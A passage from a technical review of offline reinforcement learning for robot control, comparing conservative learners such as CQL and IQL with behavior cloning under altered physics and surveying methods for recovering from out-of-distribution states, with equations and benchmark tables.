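| RankQ, full online training | 88.0% | 84.7% | 12.3 s |

The simulated figures come from training attempts with randomized scenes and some random variation in the actions, so they aren't directly comparable with the real ones, and the order of the methods is more informative. In simulation, RankQ led Cal-QL by 13.7 percentage points. On the real robot, the final RankQ policy and Cal-QL each succeeded in 61 of 72 trials. The earlier RankQ version succeeded in 64, but a difference of three trials could easily be chance. RankQ was still faster than Cal-QL.

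The real-robot comparison also favors RankQ. To reduce failures from dropped cubes, Choi and Xu raised the signal threshold for opening the gripper from 0.50 to 0.65 for the earlier RankQ version and to 0.90 for the final one. They kept it at 0.50 for Cal-QL and the starting model, which did worse with higher thresholds. Without the higher threshold, the final RankQ policy might well have fallen behind Cal-QL.

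This is some evidence that staying near recorded behavior can keep a policy from exploiting a simulator's quirks. The recordings came from a model trained on real-robot demonstrations, so behavior close to them may already have suited real cubes. But Cal-QL might also have learned to drop cubes with more training. RankQ had not yet learned to do so at 40 per cent of its online training, and Cal-QL learned more slowly throughout.

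Online practice in the simulator also produced nearly all of the improvement in both methods. After offline training alone, Cal-QL succeeded in 11.1 per cent of simulated attempts and RankQ in 4.2 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent for the starting model. The real-robot results therefore apply to policies trained first offline and then online, and pessimism could affect a purely offline policy differently.

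## Do conservative learners hold up better than behavior cloning?

Few studies directly compare conservative learners with behavior cloning (BC) under changed physics. The clearest comparison, on a simulated vessel, found little difference. Tests with new starting states, game levels or goals are more common, but their results conflict. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) has beaten BC by more than 70 percentage points on some tasks and lost by a similar margin on others.

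### What cloning controls for

BC learns from the same dataset as CQL, IQL or TD3+BC and also stays near the recorded actions, but it uses neither rewards nor value estimates. If IQL holds up better than BC on a weakened robot, the explanation must involve IQL's value estimates and how it uses them, since both policies learned from the same narrow data.

Two of the conservative algorithms also reduce to BC, TD3+BC when the weight on its value term is zero and IQL when $\beta=0$. If staying near the recorded actions were enough to protect a policy from changed physics, BC should be at least as robust as either algorithm.

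Conservative learners and behavior cloning (BC) are easiest to compare fairly when the data comes from a single good policy. With mixed data, BC also copies the bad behavior, so its return under the original physics is often lower and has less room to fall when the physics changes.

### How small errors compound

The usual argument against behavior cloning is that its errors compound. Ross and Bagnell gave a standard version in 2010 for episodes of $T$ steps, each with a reward of at most 1.

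1. In states the expert visits, the clone makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step.
2. A mistake can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the clone has no examples to follow and may keep making mistakes.
3. In the worst case, the clone earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

A mistake at step $t$ then costs up to $T-t+1$, so the expected loss is at most

$$\epsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

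With $T=1000$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the clone loses up to 50 of a possible 1,000. With $T=2000$ it loses up to 200 of 2,000, so doubling the episode length quadruples the maximum loss. A policy that always recovered from a mistake within 10 steps would lose at most about 1 in the shorter episode. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to observations missing from the demonstrations.

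If a weak motor or a push drives the robot out of familiar states, the part of the argument about the clone's own mistakes no longer applies. Even a perfect clone, with $\epsilon=0$, leaves those states, and the expert it copied may too. More recordings of the same behavior would reduce $\epsilon$ but would not prevent departures caused by the new physics.

The rest of the argument still holds. The robot is in a state with no training examples, and the loss can last until the end of the episode. If the physics moves the robot into such a state with probability $\delta$ per step, the worst-case loss over an episode of $T$ steps is about $\delta T^2/2$.

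Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, bound how far changed dynamics can shift what a fixed policy experiences. A later paper, *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026), gives a version for states alone. If the next-state probabilities change by at most $\rho$ in total variation, the distribution of visited states changes by at most

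$$\frac{\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.001$, up to 9.9 per cent of the policy's discounted time can move to other states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum return is $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, and the policy can lose at most 9.9 per cent of that, or 9.9. Both the share of time moved and the maximum return contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, so the bound again contains the horizon squared, even though the policy made no mistakes. Like the earlier total-variation bound, this one is uninformative for a deterministic simulator.

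The bound applies equally to a BC policy, a CQL policy and the expert, so compounding error gives no reason to expect BC to lose more than CQL when the physics changes. Value estimates can help only if they lead to better actions once the robot is off course. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) found that offline reinforcement learning (RL) often falls short because the policy generalizes poorly to states outside the data. BC has the same weakness, since it also trains its policy only at recorded states.

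A weak motor causes another problem that the original argument doesn't cover. The motor is still weak after the policy departs from the recorded behavior, so a correction that worked in the recordings may fail. A push doesn't cause this problem because the physics returns to normal afterward.

### Cloning that prepares for other dynamics

Both papers by Agrawal and colleagues also change the imitation objective to prepare for altered dynamics. The learner minimizes its imitation error on the states the expert would reach under the worst dynamics in a permitted set. The data come only from the nominal dynamics, so training does this by giving more weight to recorded states where the learner imitates poorly.

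Suppose a clone's error is 0.01 on 90 per cent of the recorded states and 0.11 on the rest, for an average of 0.02. If the worst case moves another 10 per cent of the weight to the poorly imitated states, the average rises to 0.03. Errors on those states then count for more in training, which could matter if a weak motor makes them more common.

Both papers report better results than ordinary BC under perturbed dynamics, so the same recordings can produce a more robust policy than BC learns from them. But reweighting can't supply examples from unrecorded states, and the learner still copies what the expert did when the motors worked normally. Both papers mainly compare against other imitation learners, so they don't show whether CQL or IQL would do better.

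### When conservative learning beats cloning

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which conservative learning has the advantage. Two of the four researchers, Kumar and Levine, had also helped develop CQL.

The analysis describes the data by a number $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair occurs in the dataset. Data from the optimal policy itself have $C^*=1$. Let $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states and $N$ the number of recorded transitions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected shortfall from the optimal return is at most

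$$\text{BC: }\;\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}\qquad\qquad\text{Conservative RL: }\;\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}$$

$H$ is not squared because the analysis assumes that an episode's total return is at most 1, as in a task with a single reward for success. A departure can then lower the return by at most 1, whereas it could otherwise lose the reward from every later step. The walking robots in D4RL earn rewards at every step, so they don't fit this assumption.

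The first term for BC does not shrink with more recordings, because BC copies the flaws of an imperfect expert. With $H=100$ and $C^*=1.01$, this term is 0.5, half the largest possible return. Both terms for conservative RL shrink towards zero as the number of recordings grows.

This advantage disappears with perfect expert data. Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can then guarantee a shortfall below roughly $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$, which BC already achieves. The shortfall comes from states missing from the data, where either kind of learner can only guess. A push that knocks a robot out of an expert's narrow gait creates the same problem, since it puts the robot in states the data doesn't cover.

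Conservative RL can outperform behavior cloning (BC) on near-expert data if the task has few critical states, where only a few actions are good enough. A robot crossing a wide room can head in many directions and still reach the door, but it has to steer accurately through the doorway. Conservative RL can learn from rewards that many actions in the room work, while BC is trained only to copy the expert's actions. The proof of this advantage assumes that the data contain every state-action pair a minimum number of times, so it doesn't cover a robot in a state missing from the data.

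Changed physics could also make more states critical. On a slick floor, a turn that tolerated many steering commands may tolerate only a few.

The other favorable condition is noisy data. When an expert sometimes makes mistakes, the data also includes its recoveries. If the noise gives good coverage of the states and actions the optimal policy uses, the bound for conservative RL grows with $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$, which for $H=100$ is a factor of 10 instead of 100.

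Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks that involve opening drawers and grasping objects. The noisy datasets included failed attempts and were the same size as the expert datasets. The table gives success rates.

| Task | BC, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
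| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

CQL with noisy data beat BC with expert data by 59 to 73 percentage points. When both learned from expert data, tuned CQL led BC by 9 to 32 points. Switching CQL to noisy data added another 40 to 62, which was most of the lead. The comparison has no BC policy trained on the noisy data, so it doesn't show how much of that gain required value estimates. On a simple grid task, conservative RL did much better than BC as the share of random data increased.

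CQL's advantage also depended on tuning, which used only the recorded data. With expert data from a medium-sized maze for a four-legged robot, BC succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, untuned CQL 20.8 per cent and tuned CQL 55.9 per cent. When the recordings began from more varied positions, tuned CQL succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time and BC 55.2 per cent. BC did better on one set of human demonstrations, of a robotic hand opening a door, with 86.3 per cent against 79.1 per cent for tuned CQL.

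None of these experiments changed the physics between training and testing, so they are only indirect evidence about changed physics. That evidence is strongest for a push. If noisy data include the state the push leaves the robot in, the correction recorded there should still work, because the push doesn't change the physics. The evidence is weaker for a weak motor, because CQL's values still rank actions by how well they worked at full strength.

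### When cloning does better

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that behavior cloning did better than conservative learners in unfamiliar environments. They used Procgen, a set of 16 two-dimensional video games with automatically generated levels. The training data for each game were a million steps that fully trained PPO agents took on 200 levels. They used 50 more levels to choose settings and 100 new ones for the test.

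One study trained BC, BCQ, CQL, IQL and two transformer-based policies five times each. BC had the highest average score across the games, on both the training levels and the new levels. Every offline method scored below PPO.

To check whether BC did better only because expert data suits an imitator, Mediratta and colleagues also mixed in recordings from an agent half as good as the expert. BC still did better on new levels. But when they trained and tested each algorithm on the same single level with mixed data, the conservative learners matched or beat BC on most games. CQL and IQL worked as expected in this usual setting and fell behind only when the data came from many levels.

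With mixed data, the average drop from training levels to new levels was similar for all the methods. BC led on new levels mainly because it had learned the training levels better. In a hypothetical case where BC falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and CQL from 0.3 to 0.2, both lose 0.1, but BC keeps 80 per cent of its score and CQL keeps 67 per cent. Comparing the share of return each method keeps would make BC look more robust just because it started higher.

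With the dataset fixed at a million steps, raising the number of training levels from 200 towards 100,000 substantially improved every method's scores on new levels. Using ten times as many steps from the original 200 levels improved scores only slightly.

Mediratta and colleagues also tested the methods on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the program must find and buy a described product. The methods learned from 452 human demonstrations. BC had a higher average score than CQL and BCQ on both the training instructions and 500 test instructions.

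These tests changed levels and tasks, not physical properties. Formally, a new Procgen level has new transition dynamics, because a wall may block a step to the right in one level but not in another. But the levels differ mainly in layout and contents, much of which the policy can see on the screen. A robot's state usually doesn't include its motor strength, so its policy can't directly observe when that changes.

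Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) show in *Generalization in offline RL* that the amount of pessimism need not matter, so excessive pessimism may not explain why CQL and IQL did worse. They trained networks on deliberately pessimistic values for a simulated two-joint arm. The arm's shoulder was at one of four points around a circle during training and at other points in the test.

The arm performed nearly optimally in the test when the pessimism followed the same pattern at all four points, even with values too low by ten times the maximum return. Stronger pessimism made the test results worse when the pattern varied from point to point, although in theory such values can still rank the actions correctly at every training point. The network has to fill in values between those points, and an uneven pattern can make it rank the actions incorrectly.

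In CQL and IQL, the pattern depends on which actions the data cover. Weltevrede and colleagues didn't test changed physics, but their result suggests that reducing pessimism would not necessarily make a policy generalize better.

### New targets and real hardware

In the same experiment, one of IQL and CQL can do better than BC while the other does worse. *DiSA-IQL* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained all three to steer a simulated soft snake robot to a target, using recordings from one trained policy. One test used 500 targets from the same region as in training, and another used 500 targets from both that region and one the data did not cover.

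| Targets | BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar region only | 99.2% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| Familiar and unfamiliar regions | 58.8% | 33.2% | 75.8% |

BC reached about 18 per cent of the unfamiliar targets and IQL about 58 per cent, assuming that half the targets in the harder test were in the familiar region and that the policies did as well there as in the easier test. CQL reached almost none, but it had also failed to learn the task well in the familiar region, and He and colleagues suggest that more tuning might have helped.

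IQL's success rate in the harder test rose to 91.2 per cent with an added penalty for rarely recorded state-action pairs. The penalty's formula makes it doubtful that extra pessimism caused the increase. The penalty is proportional to $\log N/N$, where $N$ is the number of times a pair occurs, so it is zero for a pair recorded only once. Its weight also falls to zero by the end of training. In any case, only the targets moved in this test, and the robot's physics stayed the same.

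Results from real robots show a similar split. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, trained policies to push a cube with a three-fingered robot and tested each policy on the system that had produced its data, either a simulator or real robots. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Data | Success in the data | BC | CQL | IQL |
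|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, expert | 95% | 83% | 3% | 88% |
| Real robots, expert | 92% | 74% | 54% | 75% |
| Real robots, expert and weaker policy | 51% | 48% | 14% | 68% |
| Real robots, many stages of training | 49% | 29% | 2% | 66% |

With expert data from real robots, IQL and BC did equally well. With mixed data, IQL did much better because its value estimates let it favor the successful recordings. CQL did worse than BC on all four datasets, even though Gürtler and colleagues had searched for settings that worked.

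These policies faced some physical variation, because real robots differ slightly from one another and wear and dust change their friction. But the training data came from the same robots and already reflected much of that variation. IQL's advantage with mixed data is therefore better evidence that it can learn from uneven recordings than that it is robust to new physics.

### Tests with changed physics

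The vessel study by Lesy and colleagues is the most direct comparison. Behavior cloning and CQL did about equally well when the vessel's turn rate and mass changed, so CQL's value estimates didn't visibly help or hurt robustness.

That test was unlikely to reveal a difference, though, because both policies had learned to steer much like the one expert that supplied the data. Mixed data would test the value estimates better because the two methods would then learn different behavior.

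Several larger perturbation studies, including those by Ayabe and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, leave out BC. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) adds random noise to the actions of policies trained on D4RL data. It compares TD3+BC and CQL with two methods that steer the robot back towards familiar states, but not with BC.

The lack of a behavior-cloning control matters most for the worst-case motor faults on HalfCheetah, where the offline policies kept only about 6 per cent of their return. If a clone of the same expert kept about as little, the value estimates would have done no additional harm, but if it kept 40 per cent, they would be the likely cause of the larger loss. The tests with new levels and targets can't replace this control because they don't change motor strength.

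## Does staying close to the data leave a policy unable to recover?

A policy that stays close to the data can still be able to recover. CQL, IQL and TD3+BC train the policy only in recorded states, so if a push moves it outside those states, its response depends on how its network extrapolates. Adding explicit recovery training to CQL greatly reduced the damage from short disturbances in simulation, which suggests that ordinary conservative training can leave a policy poor at recovering.

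### Commands that no training step checked

Mao and colleagues describe the difficulty in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, the 2024 paper that introduced the recovery method SCAS. They define the out-of-distribution (OOD) state problem as an agent meeting states outside the offline dataset during a test, behaving uncontrollably and performing worse. OOD actions, by contrast, cause trouble during training.

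Each training step adjusts the policy's output at a recorded state. During a test, a push or a weak motor can take the robot to a state that no training step used. The network still outputs a command there, but only as a by-product of fitting the recorded states, and the command may move the robot even further from the data.

Policies can stray outside the recorded states even without a change in physics. Mao and colleagues plotted the states that trained policies reached, and both CQL and TD3+BC strayed outside the recorded ones. In *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022) tested CQL and BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy's actions within the range of the data. They trained policies on medium-expert HalfCheetah data, ran each one for 100,000 steps and plotted the states. These policies covered only part of the dataset and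 also reached states outside it. Such plots compress 17 dimensions into two, so they give only a rough idea of how far the policies strayed.

An unfamiliar state isn't always harmful. As Zhang and colleagues point out, HalfCheetah starts each episode in a random state that varies by up to ±0.1 in each of 17 dimensions, but a D4RL dataset of a million steps contains only about 1,000 starts. Halving each dimension's range gives 131,072 boxes, and the recorded starts occupy fewer than 1 per cent of them. Nearly every test therefore begins in a box with no recorded start, yet offline policies can still score close to expert level on this robot. Networks often work despite small gaps between recorded states. Recovery is more doubtful when the robot leaves the recorded region altogether.

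### A push in one dimension

A simple system shows how much depends on extrapolation. Let $x$ be the lean of a balancing robot and $u$ the command that corrects it, with

$$x' = 1.2x + u$$

Without a command, the lean grows by 20 per cent at every step. The expert uses $u=-1.1x$, which gives $x'=0.1x$ and removes 90 per cent of any lean in one step. The data covers only leans between −0.1 and 0.1, so the recorded commands lie between −0.11 and 0.11. Suppose a learner copies the expert perfectly within that range of leans.

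If the network's output stays flat beyond the recorded range, the command for any lean $x$ above 0.1 is −0.11. The next lean is $1.2x-0.11$, which is smaller than $x$ only if $0.2x<0.11$, or $x<0.55$. The robot returns to the recorded range in 13 steps after a push to 0.5, but after a push to 0.6 its lean exceeds 2 within 20 steps.

With motors at 70 per cent strength, the same command has an effect of only −0.077, and the limit falls to 0.385, so the push to 0.5 now topples the robot. Inside the recorded range, the robot still balances easily, with $x'=0.43x$, so a test without a push would not reveal the problem.

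If the network instead continues the expert's straight line, the policy recovers from every push at either motor strength, as long as the motors can deliver the command. A third network might output zero outside the range, and then every push beyond 0.1 would topple the robot.

| Command beyond the recorded range | Limit of recovery, full strength | Limit of recovery, 70% strength |
|---|---|---|
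| Falls to zero | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stays flat | 0.55 | 0.385 |
| Continues the line $u=-1.1x$ | None | None |

The three policies are identical in every recorded state. TD3+BC's cloning penalty is zero for all of them, and neither CQL's penalty nor IQL's weighted cloning distinguishes between them. So when the data is narrow, neither the data nor the constraint on actions determines whether a policy can recover, and the same is true of behavior cloning.

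CQL, IQL and TD3+BC compare an action with the actions recorded in the same state, so they don't impose a single limit on commands across all states. A stricter rule that kept commands between −0.11 and 0.11 in every state would prevent any policy from recovering from a lean above 0.55.

### Training in slightly disturbed states

One remedy is to train the policy just outside the data. Zhang and colleagues do this with state deviation correction (SDC), which keeps CQL's critic and adds a recovery term to the actor's training:

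1. Add a little random noise to a recorded state $s$ to produce a disturbed state $\hat s$.
2. Let the policy choose an action in $\hat s$, and predict the next state with a learned model of the dynamics.
3. Use another model, trained on recorded pairs of successive states, to generate a state that would normally follow $s$.
4. Adjust the policy so that the predicted next state moves closer to the normal one.

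In the one-dimensional system, noise might move a recorded lean of 0.1 to 0.11. The normal next lean is 0.01, so the policy should choose

$$u = 0.01 - 1.2\times0.11 = -0.122$$

The flat policy would choose −0.11. The recovery term therefore makes the response steeper at the edge of the data, which could also improve the extrapolation further out. But a lean of 0.6 would still be far outside the policy's training data.

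SDC also needs data that shows what a command does. The expert in this example always chooses $-1.1x$, so a model that predicts $x'=0.1x$ and ignores the command fits the recordings perfectly. With that model, changing the policy's command would never change the predicted state, so the recovery term would give the policy no training signal. Some random variation in the recorded commands would fix this, but the model would still describe healthy motors. With motors at 70 per cent strength, the command of −0.122 would leave a lean of about 0.047 instead of 0.01.

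*Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang, Yao and Tan, presents out-of-sample state recovery (OSR), a method that doesn't need to predict the next state. OSR learns an inverse dynamics model, which takes a current state and a desired next state and outputs an action to get from one to the other. The policy learns to copy that action in disturbed states. OSR also keeps CQL's critic penalty.

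The inverse model learns partly from examples that pair a disturbed state with the action recorded in the original state. These examples are inexact because that action might not lead from the disturbed state to the desired one. The error is minor when the noise is small, but with larger noise the policy may learn to repeat the old action instead of correcting the disturbance.

A variant, OSR-v, changes the critic's training instead of adding a term to the actor's. It replaces CQL's penalty with

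$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s,s'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(\tilde s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim I(\cdot|\tilde s,s')}\,Q(\tilde s,a)\Big]$$

where $\tilde s$ is a recorded or disturbed state and $I$ is the inverse model. Training lowers the values of the policy's own actions and raises those of actions that should lead back to the data. Jiang and colleagues prove that, on the recorded states alone, this is equivalent to CQL's penalty. OSR-v therefore extends CQL's pessimism to nearby unrecorded states.

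What a policy can learn from either method depends on the size of the noise. When Zhang and colleagues used too little noise, the policy never trained in unfamiliar states and failed from a new starting point. When they used too much, the normal next state was too far away to be a useful target. For OSR on medium-expert HalfCheetah data, raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the score in undisturbed tests from 94.6 to 33.6.

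### Recovery after a knock

Jiang and colleagues tested CQL, SDC, OSR and OSR-v on robots knocked off course by 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions. All four methods learned from D4RL's medium-expert data. The table gives normalized scores, averaged over four training runs.

| Robot | Random steps | CQL | SDC | OSR | OSR-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 62.4 | 101.3 | 94.7 | 99.1 |
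| HalfCheetah | 5 | 56.2 | 100.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 42.1 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 79.8 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 98.7 | 105.3 | 114.3 | 112.9 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 81.1 | 102.7 | 113.3 | 110.3 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 52.0 | 95.6 | 110.1 | 106.7 |
| Hopper | 0 | 111.0 | 112.9 | 113.1 | 113.2 |
| Hopper | 5 | 110.4 | 112.0 | 111.4 | 112.5 |
| Hopper | 20 | 54.4 | 89.2 | 106.1 | 105.6 |

Hopper gives the fairest comparison because all four methods score about the same there without random steps. After 20 random steps, CQL keeps 49 per cent of its score, SDC 79 per cent and OSR 94 per cent. CQL keeps 67 per cent on HalfCheetah and 53 per cent on Walker2d, while OSR keeps 97 and 96 per cent.

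Some of the scores without a knock come from earlier papers, so CQL's percentages may compare different training runs. Comparing the 5-step and 20-step tests avoids this problem and shows the same pattern. The longer knock lowers CQL's score by a further 25 per cent on HalfCheetah, 36 per cent on Walker2d and 51 per cent on Hopper, but lowers OSR's by only 3 to 5 per cent.

These results support the hypothesis that CQL's policies lack recovery behavior that training could supply. They also show that training can add this behavior without removing pessimism. OSR-v applies much the same penalty as CQL, but to a wider set of states. On Hopper, it scores 105.6 after the longest knock, almost twice CQL's score.

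However, OSR's recovery terms also train the actor to copy the inverse model's actions in recorded states as well as disturbed ones, which is a form of cloning. In a separate comparison on HalfCheetah without knocks, adding ordinary cloning raised CQL's score from 62.4 to 85.7, and cloning in noisy states raised it to 91.8, close to OSR's 94.7. Jiang and colleagues report no results with knocks for these versions, so some of OSR's robustness could come from cloning or from a better gait.

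The experiment can't show that pessimism caused CQL's poor recovery either, because it includes no behavior cloning policy, online-trained policy or offline learner without the penalty. In the comparison without knocks, removing the pessimism from OSR by replacing its CQL critic with an ordinary one cut the HalfCheetah score from 94.7 to 47.5.

The disturbance was also unusual. Jiang and colleagues give the size of the random actions as 0.001, a tiny fraction of a full command. If these actions replaced the policy's own, the test resembled switching off the motors for up to 20 steps. The physics then returned to normal, as after a push, so the test provides little evidence about how a policy would cope with a permanently weak motor.

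### Steering towards good states

SDC and OSR steer the robot towards states that usually come next in the data, whether or not those states are good. In medium-expert data, for example, half the recordings come from a mediocre policy. SCAS, the method of Mao and colleagues, instead gives more weight to recorded next states with high values.

It starts, like SDC, by adding noise to a recorded state $s$ to get $\hat s$. A learned dynamics model $M$ then predicts where the policy's action in $\hat s$ would lead. Training makes the recorded next state $s'$ more likely under that prediction, but weights each recording by how much the value improved from $s$ to $s'$:

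$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal{D},\,\hat s}\Big[e^{\kappa(V(s')-V(s))}\,\log M\big(s'\,|\,\hat s,\pi(\hat s)\big)\Big]$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how strongly a next state's value affects its weight. Suppose $V(s)=50$, and similar situations in the data led to next states worth 52 and 48. With $\kappa=1$, the weights are 7.4 and 0.14. The better outcome counts about 55 times as much, so the policy learns to aim for it from the disturbed state. With $\kappa=0$, both outcomes would count equally.

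SCAS uses recorded next states as targets, so it doesn't need SDC's extra model of which states normally follow. The same term discourages unfamiliar actions. Without noise, the policy has to reach the recorded next state from the recorded current state. If different actions lead to different states, only the recorded action achieves this, and the rule becomes a form of weighted cloning similar to IQL's last step.

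Mao and colleagues report that SCAS was more robust in perturbed environments. They tested this by adding random noise to the actions. That is harder than a single knock in that the disturbance doesn't stop, but it doesn't replace a test with a motor that is consistently weak.

The SCAS results isolate the effect of recovery training less well than the SDC and OSR results do. SCAS uses a single term to handle both unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states, so it differs from CQL and TD3+BC in how it handles each. SDC and OSR keep CQL's critic penalty and add recovery training, so their gains are easier to attribute to that training.

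### Following the density of the data

In *Back to the Manifold*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) keep the original policy unchanged and add a separate recovery policy that takes over in states outside the training data. They tested this on a real robot arm, with an original policy trained by behavior cloning.

The method first trains a network $E$ to convert a camera image into a point in three-dimensional space. If an action $a$ moves the gripper, that point has to move by the same amount:

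$$E(s') = E(s) + a$$

A direction in this space is therefore also a command to the robot. Another network estimates the density $\rho$ of the demonstrations at each point, given the position of the object the robot must pick up. The recovery policy moves the gripper in the direction that increases the density fastest.

The robot carries out a weighted mixture of the two policies' commands,

$$\bar\rho\,\pi(s) + (1-\bar\rho)\,\pi_R(s)$$

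where $\pi_R$ is the recovery policy and $\bar\rho$ is the density rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a familiar position with $\bar\rho=0.9$, the command is 90 per cent cloning. If a push lowers $\bar\rho$ to 0.2, it is 80 per cent recovery.

The main task was to pick up a small plastic cylinder and drop it into a larger one. The cloned policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, completed the task 25 per cent of the time in 20 trials without a push, and adding recovery raised this to 55 per cent. Even when nothing pushed it, the robot's own small errors apparently took it to places where the cloned policy worked badly.

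For the push test, Reichlin and colleagues placed the object where the cloned policy could normally complete the task, and moved the gripper in a random direction at the start. After the push, the robot grasped the object in 30 per cent of trials with cloning alone and completed the task in 10 per cent. With recovery, it always grasped the object and completed the task in 70 per cent of trials.

In another task, where the robot had to push the object across the table, recovery raised the success rate only from 20 to 25 per cent. Being close to the demonstrations is not enough if the original policy performs badly there.

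The push test shows that a robot can recover with the original policy unchanged, but the recovery policy used data beyond the demonstrations. Reichlin and colleagues trained $E$ on a further 1,741 steps in which the arm moved as evenly as possible through its workspace. These data showed what actions do away from the demonstrated paths. The experiment had no conservative learner, so it provides little evidence about whether pessimism makes recovery harder.

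A robot arm is an easy case for this method. It can stop and move back in a straight line, and a motor at 70 per cent strength would still move it in roughly the right direction. But a running robot that has lost its balance may need to take a quick step away from its usual posture before it can return, so the most direct way back may make it fall.

*CDSA* (2024) adapts density-following to offline reinforcement learning. It estimates how to change the current state to make it more typical of the data, then uses an inverse dynamics model to find an action that would produce that change. It adds this action to the one the original policy chose. In the paper's experiments, this method was more stable than calculating the correction from a predicted next state.

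Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build density into the training of the policy. They criticize SCAS for relying on accurate predictions of the next state, which are difficult when the environment is random. Their own method, DASP, rewards actions that lead to states common in the data:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s'\sim T}\big[\log d^{\pi_b}(s')\big]$$

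Here $d^{\pi_b}(s')$ is the density of states that the behavior policy visits. If one action leads to a state ten times as common as the state another action leads to, the first action's score is higher by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. DASP uses this score alongside the usual action values. It predicts a compressed description of the likely outcome from the current state and action, then estimates the density from that description.

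DASP outperformed several related methods on D4RL's walking and maze tasks. However, its density score comes from recordings under the nominal dynamics, so with a weak motor it may favor an action that no longer leads back to the data. The score can also favor bad states that are common in the data. If the data contain many steps of a robot struggling on its back, the action values have to outweigh the high density of that position. SCAS addresses this problem by weighting its targets by value.

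### Can recorded stumbles teach recovery?

Recovery training may be unnecessary if the dataset already contains stumbles and the actions that corrected them. In the one-dimensional system, if the data showed the expert correcting leans of up to 1 instead of 0.1, even a network whose output stayed flat beyond the data would recover from leans of up to 5.5 at full motor strength. Broader data would solve most of the problem without any change in the algorithm. Consistent with this, Ayabe and colleagues got better worst-case results from lower-grade data on HalfCheetah and Ant.

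But a recorded failure doesn't necessarily include a recovery. Recording usually stops when Hopper or Walker2d falls, so the data show which actions led to the fall but not how the robot could have recovered. The recorded stumble must also resemble the one in the test, since learning to correct a forward lean may not help much after a sideways push.

A navigation experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that this knowledge can be local. An agent had to move around an obstacle to reach a goal. The dataset contained everything a SAC agent had experienced until its training converged, so it presumably included many early mistakes. All the recorded runs started at a height of 0.8 or below on a map running from −1 to 1, and the test runs started between 0.8 and 0.9. CQL and BEAR failed from these new positions, while SDC did much better. CQL did not learn from mistakes elsewhere on the map what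 to do just outside the recorded starting area.

Replacing good data with failures can also make a policy worse. Zhang and colleagues mixed expert and random HalfCheetah data in datasets of a million steps. As the share of random data rose from 50 to 90 per cent, CQL's score fell from 67.8 to 34.7 and SDC's fell from 88.4 to 70.2. These tests didn't include pushes.

Even when the data include successful recoveries, pessimism can affect whether the policy uses them. Suppose the behavior policy chose a successful correction in 10 per cent of stumbles and a failing action in the other 90 per cent. The correction is worth 5 more. If the policy chooses it with probability $p$, CQL's idealized objective for this one decision is

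$$5p-\alpha\left(\frac{p^2}{0.1}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{0.9}-1\right)$$

With $\alpha=1$, the best value of $p$ is about 0.33, so the policy makes the correction in only a third of stumbles. With $\alpha=0.2$, it always makes the correction. Plain cloning would make it in 10 per cent of stumbles, and IQL's weighted cloning with $\beta=1$ in about 94 per cent. A conservative learner can therefore learn more from recorded stumbles than cloning does, but too strong a penalty can suppress a correction that worked in the data.

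## Is the fragility caused by pessimism or by narrow data?

Narrow data appears to explain more of the fragility than pessimism does. When Ayabe and colleagues trained the same conservative algorithms on lower-quality data, most of their disadvantage under worst-case motor faults disappeared. We can't rule out that pessimism could still contribute, because no published study appears to have varied its strength on a fixed dataset and then changed the physics.

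### The same algorithms with different data

Ayabe and colleagues retrained BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on D4RL's medium and medium-expert data. They kept each algorithm's settings the same for every dataset. For example, TD3+BC always used $c=2.5$. The table gives average returns under nominal physics, random faults and adversarial faults, in that order.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
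| Offline, expert data | 2,533 / 1,624 / 376 | 10,814 / 7,756 / 595 | 4,467 / 3,090 / −1,280 |
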